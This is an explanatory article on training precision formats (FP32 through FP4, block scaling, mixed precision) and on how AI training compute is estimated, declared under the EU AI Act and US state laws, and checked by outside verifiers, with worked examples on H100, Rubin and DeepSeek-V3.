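# Checking an AI Developer's Declared Training Precision and Training Compute from Outside

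## What are training precision and training compute?

Training precision is the number format, or more often the mix of formats, that chips use for the arithmetic of training an AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that training. Developers of large language models sometimes publish one or both. Training compute also matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of it.

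A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training runs text through those layers as tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, which is multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products. Chips do it faster when each number has fewer bits, so the precision a developer chooses affects how much training compute a given machine can deliver in a month.

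### Number formats and rounding

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent that fixes the rough size, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits. With M mantissa bits, an ordinary value is

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent} - \text{bias}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{mantissa}}{2^{M}}\right)$$

where the bias is a fixed offset that makes negative exponents possible. In the 8-bit format E4M3 (4 exponent bits, 3 mantissa bits, bias 7), an exponent field of 8 and a mantissa field of 5 give 2 × 1.625 = 3.25. The neighbouring values are 3.0 and 3.5, so a chip that has to store 3.3 stores 3.25.

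A format's exponent bits mostly determine its range and its mantissa bits its rounding error, as *FP8-LM* (2023), a paper on 8-bit training, points out. The rounding error is at most half the gap between neighbouring values. Relative to the stored value, it is largest at powers of two, where it can reach 2 to the power of −(M + 1) for a format with M mantissa bits. This relative limit doesn't hold close to zero, where the format runs out of exponents, so the gaps stop shrinking and the smallest inputs round to zero.

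| Format | Bits | Sign / exponent / mantissa | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.000006% |
| TF32 | 19 (stored in 32) | 1 / 8 / 10 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.4% |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 6% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 12.5% |
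| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 25% |
| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers, no exponent | 127 | varies: 0.4% at the top of the range, 50% one step from zero |

BF16 and TF32 are FP32 with a shorter mantissa, and E5M2 is FP16 with a shorter mantissa, as *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) notes. The same paper recommends E4M3 for weights and for activations (the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer), and E5M2 for gradients, the numbers that determine which way training moves each weight. INT8 is an integer format, which *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) describes as a whole number times a scale, plus an optional offset. Its values are evenly spaced, so the rounding error has the same absolute size everywhere and is proportionally largest for small values.

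A format's name also doesn't fully determine the arithmetic. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test values, records that an input of 1,000, which is too large for E4M3, becomes 448 under one convention and "not a number" under another. The industry specification permits both conventions.

### Block scaling

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If a layer's weights are mostly around 0.01, direct conversion rounds those weights to zero. To prevent this, developers split the numbers into small blocks and give each block its own scale factor, usually chosen so that the largest magnitude in the block maps to 6.

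Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.03. The ideal scale is 0.03 / 6 = 0.005. A weight of 0.011 divided by this scale is 2.2, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.010. A weight of 0.001 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero, so the block still loses its smallest values.

NVIDIA, the chip maker, compares two versions of this scheme in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). In MXFP4, 32 values share a scale that must be a power of two. The nearest power of two above 0.005 is about 0.0078, which puts the largest value in the example at 3.84 instead of 6. It then rounds to 4, leaving 6 unused. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in E4M3, which can come much closer to 0.005. Another scale, stored in FP32 and applied to the whole array, keeps the block scales within E4M3's range. The scales add little storage, bringing the total to 4.25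 bits per value for MXFP4 and about 4.5 for NVFP4.

### One training step in mixed precision

Large training runs that use FP4 or FP8 also use higher-precision formats. In this approach, called mixed precision, most matrix multiplications run in a low-precision format and numerically sensitive steps run in a higher one. NVIDIA's NVFP4 report details a mixed-precision run that trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Most of the run's computation happens in linear layers, which multiply incoming activations by a matrix of weights.

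1. **Forward pass.** The chip rounds the weights and the incoming activations to FP4, with block scales, and multiplies them. It adds up the products in FP32 and hands the result on in BF16 or FP32.
2. **Backward pass.** Starting from the error in the model's prediction, the chip works back through the layers and computes gradients. Each linear layer needs two multiplications here: one for the gradient of its activations, which the layer below needs, and one for the gradient of its weights. Both take FP4 inputs. NVIDIA rounds gradients up or down at random, with odds that make the errors average out.
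3. **Update.** The weight gradients accumulate in FP32. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes, applies them to the master weights, a separate FP32 copy of the parameters. The next step begins by rounding this copy to FP4 again.

The first and third steps use wide formats because narrow ones round away small additions. In E4M3, the next value after 16 is 18, so adding 0.9 to a running total of 16 leaves it at 16, however often the chip repeats the addition. The master weights guard against the same problem. In BF16, the next value after 1 is about 1.008. If an optimiser adds 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1 a thousand times, the weight stays at 1, while an FP32 copy would reach 2.

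In NVIDIA's run, the attention components (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another), the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, the output layer and the normalisation steps all used BF16 or FP32 instead of FP4. NVIDIA also kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network, because it had found that training broke down when every linear layer used FP4. It also suggests switching to BF16 for the last stretch of training when a developer wants the lowest possible error, which would change the format partway through the run.

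"Trained in FP8" also describes only part of the training: most of the matrix multiplications, but not the accumulators, the master weights or the layers that the developer didn't convert to FP8. NVIDIA says the FP8 units of its H100 chip take 8-bit inputs and accumulate in FP32 or FP16, under software that mixes FP8 with 16-bit arithmetic. The high-precision weights also take up more storage than the low-precision ones. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the FP32 master weights take 48 GB and a 4-bit copy takes about 7 GB.

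### Operations, peak rates and utilisation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is the number of FLOPs used in training. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOPs per second. NVIDIA writes this rate as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with a count of FLOPs. A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is 10^12 FLOP/s, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15. Integer operations aren't floating-point, so datasheets give INT8 rates in TOPS, trillions of operations per second.

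A chip's peak rate is the speed it would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. It depends on both the number format and the circuit used. NVIDIA lists the A100's peak FP16 rate as 78 TFLOP/s on the ordinary cores and 312 on the Tensor Cores, which only do matrix multiplication. The table below gives peak rates for the A100, its successor the H100, and the current Rubin, in TFLOP/s except for the INT8 row. All except the FP32 rates are for Tensor Cores.

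| Format | A100 | H100 (SXM version) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 19.5 | 67 | 130 |
| TF32 | 156 | 495 | 2,000 |
| BF16 or FP16 | 312 | 990 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | none | 1,979 | 17,500 |
| FP4 (NVFP4) | none | none | 35,000 |
| INT8 (TOPS) | 624 | 1,979 | 250 |

These are dense figures. Datasheets often print sparse ones, which assume that two of every four weights are zero and that the chip skips them. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet (2021) prints both side by side. NVIDIA's H100 product page gives only the sparse Tensor Core rates, such as 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16. The dense rates are half as high, according to a footnote in an NVIDIA datasheet. NVIDIA's Rubin page marks the training rates as dense and the larger FP4 inference rate, 50 petaFLOP/s, as sparse. It has no INT8 entry, so the INT8 figure here comes from the copy of the specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million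 Times More Compute In 10 Years*.

A common rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses this rule, which is exact for the step from 16 to 8 bits on an H100. On Rubin, the same step multiplies the speed by more than four, and FP4 runs almost nine times as fast as BF16, but INT8 has become far slower than BF16. An error in the declared format therefore throws off an estimate by a larger factor on newer chips.

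The gap also means that a mixed-precision run can spend most of its multiplication time in BF16 even if most of its operations are in FP4. NVIDIA's split puts 84% of linear layers in FP4 and 16% in BF16. If the operations divide the same way and run on Rubin at peak rates, the FP4 share takes 0.84 / 35 = 0.024 units of time and the BF16 share takes 0.16 / 4 = 0.040. BF16 would then take more than 60% of the multiplication time in a run that would normally be called FP4 training. If the sensitive layers used FP8 instead of BF16, the higher-precision share of the time would fall below 30%.

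Real training runs don't reach a chip's peak rate, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations can't start until others finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. A utilisation figure should be given with its number format, because the peak depends on the format. An H100 that sustains 400 TFLOP/s is at 40% of its BF16 peak and 20% of its FP8 peak.

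### Two ways to estimate training compute

The parameter-based estimate starts from the model. If N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, then

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

The 6 comes from the training step above. In the forward pass, each weight multiplies one activation and the chip adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass has two multiplications of the same size, one for the activation gradients and one for the weight gradients, so it takes 4 FLOP. A parameter that the developer freezes needs no weight gradient, so Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP for it instead of 6.

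Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only these active parameters count towards N. The formula also leaves out the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text, but this makes little difference for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. Training mostly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would require the detailed count.

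The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Meta used 16,384 H100s to train the same model. In BF16, at an assumed utilisation of 40%, they would deliver about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second and take 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In FP8, at the same utilisation, they would take 34 days.

Number format matters only in the second, hardware-based formula. A multiplication counts as one FLOP whether its inputs have 32 bits or 4, so 6ND gives the same result at any precision. The hardware-based formula uses the chip's peak rate, which depends on the format. For mixed-precision runs, Erben and colleagues suggest considering only the matrix multiplications, since the FP32 steps between them add a negligible number of operations. When jobs in different formats share a chip and can't be separated,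 they recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format. This may overstate the total, but they accept that bias because the purpose is to catch risky models.

### What "from outside" can mean

A developer declares how many operations a training run took and which number formats it used. The operation count is a single number, but the format declaration is worth checking only if the developer specifies which multiplications used which format and for how much of the run, because "FP8" alone can describe many different practices.

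How well a verifier (the outside party that checks the developer's statements) can test the declared precision or compute depends on what the developer lets it see. With only public information, the verifier has datasheets, whatever the developer has announced about chips and tokens, and sometimes the finished model. If the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters from them, but not the training tokens.

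Access to documents supplies the missing inputs. For the hardware-based estimate, Erben and colleagues would ask for utilisation logs covering the whole run and the chips' peak rates in the format used. For the parameter-based estimate, they would ask for the architecture and token counts. Developers tend to guard architecture and data more closely than utilisation. But utilisation logs are unwieldy, because with 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers submit averages instead of a log for each chip.

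The developer wrote all of that paperwork, but sensors at the site, especially power meters, let the verifier take its own measurements. Access to the hardware allows the most thorough checks, because the verifier can then repeat part of the training on machines it trusts or collect signed readings from the chips.

The operator, the party that runs the chips, is often the developer. If the operator is a separate cloud company, it can confirm how many chips the developer rented and for how long without seeing the model. These are two of the four factors in the hardware-based estimate. The other two are utilisation and the peak rate, which depends on the developer's declared format.

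## What must developers declare, and who may check it?

As of December 2026, EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks, such as large language models) to document the computation used in training. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can demand the documents and test the models. California and New York have passed laws with a higher compute threshold than the EU's, but these require less information about training. None of these laws expressly requires a developer to declare the number format used in training.

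### The EU's threshold and paperwork

The AI Act uses training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. This presumption classifies the model as one with systemic risk. Developers of such models must also evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

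Staying just below 10^25 doesn't guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which include parameter count, dataset size and training compute.

A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Under Article 52, the two weeks can start before training ends, because they also run from when the developer learns that the model will meet the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals, developers should know this in advance because large training runs take so much planning.

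Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, Annex XI's list of required contents includes the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, "other relevant details related to the training", and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Number format could count as a relevant detail, but the annex doesn't mention it.

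The energy figure could be a separate check on the compute figure only if the two were produced independently. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption may work it out from the computational resources. An energy figure produced this way is derived from the compute figure, so agreement between the two isn't evidence that either is correct.

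It's also unclear whether integer operations count towards the 10^25 threshold. In the wording Pinsent Masons quote, the Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which it describes as an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base. An ordinary INT8 multiplication seems to fall outside this definition. But if a developer gives each block of INT8 values a shared power-of-two scale, every value is an integer scaled by an exponent, so the definition arguably covers operations on these values. The ambiguity matters less on NVIDIA's newest chips, where INT8 is so slow that few developers would train with it.

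### How the Commission wants developers to count

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in July, two weeks before the obligations took effect. Under the annex, developers are to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". They may use the hardware-based estimate, the parameter-based estimate or any other method, as long as they believe the true value is within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

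The margin matters near the threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. On an H100, assuming BF16 for a run that used FP8 halves the hardware-based estimate if the assumed utilisation stays the same.

One of the Commission's own examples illustrates this. It describes a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time, and assumes a peak rate of 989 TFLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

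$$370{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \approx 6.5 \times 10^{23}$$

The 989 is the chip's BF16 rate, although the example doesn't mention a format. With the FP8 rate, the same chip-hours would give 1.3 × 10^24. A developer that uses a hardware-based estimate therefore implicitly declares the format, and a verifier who obtains the documented assumptions can identify it from the peak rate. A developer that uses 6ND instead doesn't have to mention the format.

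The guidelines also don't explain how to average the peak rates of different formats on the same chip in a mixed-precision run, although they do explain how to average the rates of different chips. A run with NVIDIA's split of 84% FP4 and 16% BF16 on Rubin chips would average about 15.6 petaFLOP/s per chip if both parts reached their peak rates. A developer that put the FP4 peak of 35 into the formula would overstate the total by a factor of 2.2, and one that used the BF16 peak of 4 would understate it by a factor of 3.9. A utilisation figure measured against the same peak would cancel the error, but an assumed one, like the 50% in the Commission's example, wouldn't.

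Developers also have to decide which work belongs in the total. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission wants them to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, even samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used for, among other things, model evaluations, failed experiments, training "parent" models whose outputs teach a smaller model, and training reward models.

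Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can greatly increase a developer's declared total. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is 81% of the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute if the data could be reused to train other models, though they acknowledge that the Act's recitals say to include synthetic data generation.

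The Commission also excludes recomputation, in which chips repeat part of the forward pass to save memory. If they repeat all of it, they perform 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but only 6 count. A developer that reported everything the chips did would then give a figure a third too high. This is still within the Commission's margin, because the excess is 25% of the reported figure, but it leaves little room for other errors.

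### What the Commission may inspect

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can start by requesting the technical documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to cover number formats, utilisation logs and chip counts. But the request goes to the developer, so Article 91 doesn't let the Commission directly request records from a separate cloud company.

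If the documents aren't sufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. According to its *Article 92* page, the Commission can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows this access to include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

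The main question for checking a compute declaration is whether this access extends to the machines and records used in training. The regulation doesn't list training clusters or training logs, and "hosting infrastructure" means the machines that run the finished model. But the list is open-ended and allows every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, some of whom can certainly see training logs. The counterargument is that the power only covers access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a cluster that finished training months ago isn't part of the model.

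My reading doesn't settle that, so a careful verifier would rely on Article 91 for the logs. The listed forms of access don't mention power meters or repeating part of the training. The Commission might be able to arrange either with a developer's consent, but these texts don't expressly entitle it to them.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he probably has better access to the documents.

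Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Answering is optional for some requests about AI systems, as opposed to models. A model provider can be fined for giving false or incomplete answers or for refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

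The requests fell into two groups. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data, and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published those summaries. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

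Training compute isn't among the reported subjects of the requests, but it may have come up indirectly. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and the compute threshold is one of those criteria.

The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency already has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests concern what finished models can do, not how much computation was used to train them.

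### The United States

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This is ten times the EU threshold, and the wording makes clear that INT8 operations count. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't require them to publish the operation count or the number format, and it doesn't give the state a right to inspect models or training machines. In practice, each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

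New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counts integer operations and has no rule for number formats. Oversight in both states rests mainly on what developers write down and file.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An audit would help verify training compute if the auditor could see the chip-hours, utilisation and number formats behind the developer's calculation. If the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan, the compute figure remains untested.

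An earlier federal rule went further in one respect, by covering machines as well as models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, required reports from developers of models above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 such operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format for this rate, and the number of chips it takes to get there depends heavily on the format:

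| Chip | Format | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16 | about 101,000 |
| H100 | FP8 | about 51,000 |
| Rubin | BF16 | 25,000 |
| Rubin | FP4 | about 2,900 |

A threshold for a training run doesn't have this problem, provided that everyone agrees to count each operation once.

### Where the counting rules disagree

Most of the published guidance agrees on this. The 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, recommends counting every numerical operation the same, whether floating-point or integer, at any precision, because it considers the total number of operations the main driver of a model's capabilities. The Forum accepts that the workload may differ between formats but doesn't adjust for it. Like the Commission, it leaves out recomputation and discarded experiments.

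The annex to Erben and colleagues' study also says to count all operations equally, whether in FP32, FP16 or FP8, so there's no dispute about how to count ordinary FP8 training. They argue that models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions differ only marginally in capability. A section below covers the evidence for this in 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

The disagreement begins with more extreme formats. In BitNet, a type of language model with 1-bit weights, each weight is either +1 or −1. Multiplying a number by such a weight only keeps or flips its sign, so only the additions remain. For models like this, Erben and colleagues recommend counting "actual operations performed" rather than full-precision equivalents, and suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall to 0.16.

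They derive the 0.16 from energy figures for a 30-billion-parameter model. A multiplication and an addition in FP16 together take 7.66 picojoules, and the corresponding BitNet operations take 0.20:

$$\frac{5.21 + 2.45}{0.06 + 0.14} = 38.3 \qquad\qquad \frac{6}{38.3} \approx 0.16$$

I don't think this calculation supports the recommendation it accompanies. It compares energy use, but an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. Applied consistently, the same method would also give FP8 a discount, which the annex rules out. The result also depends on which energy comparison is used. The study quotes BitNet savings from 8.8 to 38.8 times, and the lower figure would give a coefficient of about 0.68 instead of 0.16. Erben and colleagues also describe 0.16ND as an estimate of *inference* compute, although they get it by dividing the coefficient for training.

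Counting the operations in a training step with 1-bit weights gives a total as low as 4 FLOP per parameter per token, which is much closer to 6 than to 0.16. The forward pass needs one addition and no multiplication, so it takes 1 FLOP instead of 2. Computing the gradient of the activations also involves the weights, so it drops from 2 to 1 if the backward pass uses their 1-bit version. Computing the gradient of the weights still takes 2, because it multiplies activations by other gradients, and neither is 1-bit.

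Erben and colleagues apply the smallest format's peak rate to every job on shared chips. This rule instead raises hardware-based estimates, but they expect such sharing to be rare in frontier training.

Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train by the simple formula, is the common example for comparing all of these rules. The 1-bit rows in the table are for a hypothetical BitNet-style model with the same number of parameters and training tokens. The shared-chip rows are for a hypothetical BF16 run of the same size on chips that also run another job, with the utilisation figure left unchanged.

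| Counting rule | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation counts once | 6ND | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| 1-bit model, additions and multiplications actually performed | 4ND | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| 1-bit model, energy-based coefficient | 0.16ND | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.1 |
| Smallest format on shared H100s (FP8) | BF16 estimate × 2 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 7.6 |
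| Smallest format on shared Rubin chips (FP4) | BF16 estimate × 8.75 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 33 |

The highest result is more than 300 times the lowest. With the energy-based coefficient, the hypothetical 1-bit model would be far below the EU threshold, and its developer would need about 154 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, compared with the 15.6 trillion implied by the simple formula. With the FP4 baseline, a run whose actual compute was 3.8 × 10^25 would appear to exceed the American threshold as well.

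These rules measure different things. Equal counting is meant to track capability. The energy-based coefficient tracks the energy the arithmetic uses, which helps predict an electricity bill. The smallest-format baseline gives a deliberately cautious upper estimate.

Since the AI Act uses compute as a proxy for capability, counting operations equally at every precision fits its purpose best. A discount could make sense if 1-bit models turned out to be much less capable for the same number of operations, but its size should then be based on capability measurements, not energy use.

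The choice of rule also changes which false declaration would benefit a developer. With equal counting and a hardware-based estimate, a developer can lower its reported compute by declaring a wider format than it used, such as BF16 for an FP8 run, because the chips' assumed peak rate is then lower. If regulators adopted a discount for very low precision, it would instead benefit from declaring a narrower format. With equal counting and 6ND, the declared format doesn't affect the total, so the developer would have to misstate the number of parameters or tokens.

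## How far can arithmetic check a declaration?

A verifier can check whether the parameter-based and hardware-based estimates of a run's training compute agree. If a developer understates the tokens but reports its chips and utilisation honestly, the two estimates won't match.

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators use this comparison to verify declared compute. The developer would submit both estimates, and the regulator could add a third based on the energy used in training. The more estimates there are, the harder it is to make a false figure fit all of them. The method also takes little extra effort, because the AI Act already lets the Commission request the inputs.

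### How much disagreement is normal?

Erben and colleagues cite earlier research showing that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. They would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of 10 as implausibly large and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. Between 2 and 10, a regulator can ask for a more detailed justification, but Erben and colleagues don't say when the regulator should stop accepting one.

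This leaves a lot of room to under-report compute near the threshold. Suppose a run took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, and the developer leaves out just over half of the tokens, so that 6ND gives 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. An honest hardware-based estimate would be 2.2 times as high. That difference justifies questioning the developer, but it's only slightly larger than the gap honest developers can produce.

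Compute estimates can differ without anyone misreporting, for example because they treat utilisation differently. The Frontier Model Forum describes the hardware-based method as chip-days multiplied by peak operations, without mentioning utilisation. Taken literally, this would overstate the compute of a run at 40% utilisation by a factor of 2.5. The Forum considers the formula-based method more precise, but Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model.

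More seriously, the comparison only tests whether a developer's statements are consistent with one another. If a developer understates tokens and utilisation by the same factor, the two estimates still agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require giving a regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

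The energy-based estimate helps less than it first seems to. Erben and colleagues would use energy to infer chip-hours, then convert those to FLOP. For the first step, a verifier could use the power formula in *Estimation*, where the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it fills in its database of AI models. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, giving about 1,376 watts per chip. A site that used 7,900 megawatt-hours would therefore have run H100s for about 5.7 million chip-hours. If the chips drew less than their rated power, the true number would be higher.

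The second step, converting chip-hours to FLOP, requires the peak rate and the utilisation, so it depends on the declared format just as the ordinary hardware-based estimate does. An independent energy reading can check the number of chips and the training time, but not how fast the chips were calculating.

### The same chips in BF16 and FP8

Assuming the wrong format changes the hardware-based estimate for an H100 by a factor of 2, and honest estimates can differ by just as much. On Rubin chips, the factor is about 4.4 between BF16 and FP8 and 8.75 between BF16 and FP4. Both factors are larger than honest estimates should differ by, but still below 10.

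Near the EU threshold, a factor of 2 can decide which rules apply. Take 8,000 H100s that train for 30 days at 40% utilisation. In BF16, they deliver

$$8{,}000 \times 30 \times 86{,}400 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \approx 8.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

With the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s and the same utilisation, the total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The same chips, dates and utilisation figure therefore put the run below 10^25 if the developer declares BF16 and above it if the developer declares FP8.

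Utilisation usually falls when a developer switches from BF16 to FP8, because only the converted matrix multiplications get faster. Suppose a BF16 run reaches 40% utilisation by multiplying at peak rate for 40 of every 100 hours and waiting for data or other chips for the remaining 60. In FP8 the multiplications take 20 hours, but the waiting still takes 60. The same work now takes 80 hours, so the run is 1.25 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Its utilisation, measured against the FP8 peak, is 25%.

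In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe two more problems with FP8 on the H100's generation of chips. The Tensor Cores keep too few digits when they add up FP8 products, and they can't apply the scale factors of small blocks. DeepSeek therefore had its chips repeatedly move partial results to the ordinary cores, which takes extra time.

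Measured speeds are lower than in the simple example. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on training software, reports 368 TFLOP/s per H100 for FP8 training of DeepSeek's V3 model on 1,024 chips. That is 19% of the FP8 peak. The table applies these rates to the 8,000 chips.

| Assumption | Rate per chip (TFLOP/s) | Compute in 30 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
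| BF16 at 40% utilisation | 396 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| FP8 at 40% utilisation | 792 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| FP8 at 25%, with the same waiting time as the BF16 run | 495 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| FP8 at 19%, the speed measured with Megatron Core | 368 | 7.6 × 10^24 |

At the measured speed, the FP8 run performs slightly less computation than the BF16 run at 40% utilisation. The measurement is for a mixture-of-experts model, which needs a lot of communication between chips, so other models may gain more from FP8. The 8,000 chips cross the EU threshold if they average more than 482 TFLOP/s each, whatever the format. To check the compute figure, a verifier would therefore do better to ask for the sustained rate per chip than to estimate it from the declared format and an assumed utilisation.

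Developers usually calculate the sustained rate from the tokens processed per second and the operations per token. Putting that rate into the hardware-based formula mostly reproduces the parameter-based estimate, so the two are bound to agree. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from the chips' activity records, or at least one calculated without the token count.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to test the method on a real run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training, the main stage of training, took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, but the same BF16 peak. The parameter-based estimate is

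$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

and dividing this by the chip-time gives the average rate per chip:

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600} \approx 340 \text{ TFLOP/s}$$

This is about 35% of an H800's BF16 peak or 17% of its FP8 peak. The chip could reach either level, so the arithmetic supports the compute figure but doesn't show which format was used.

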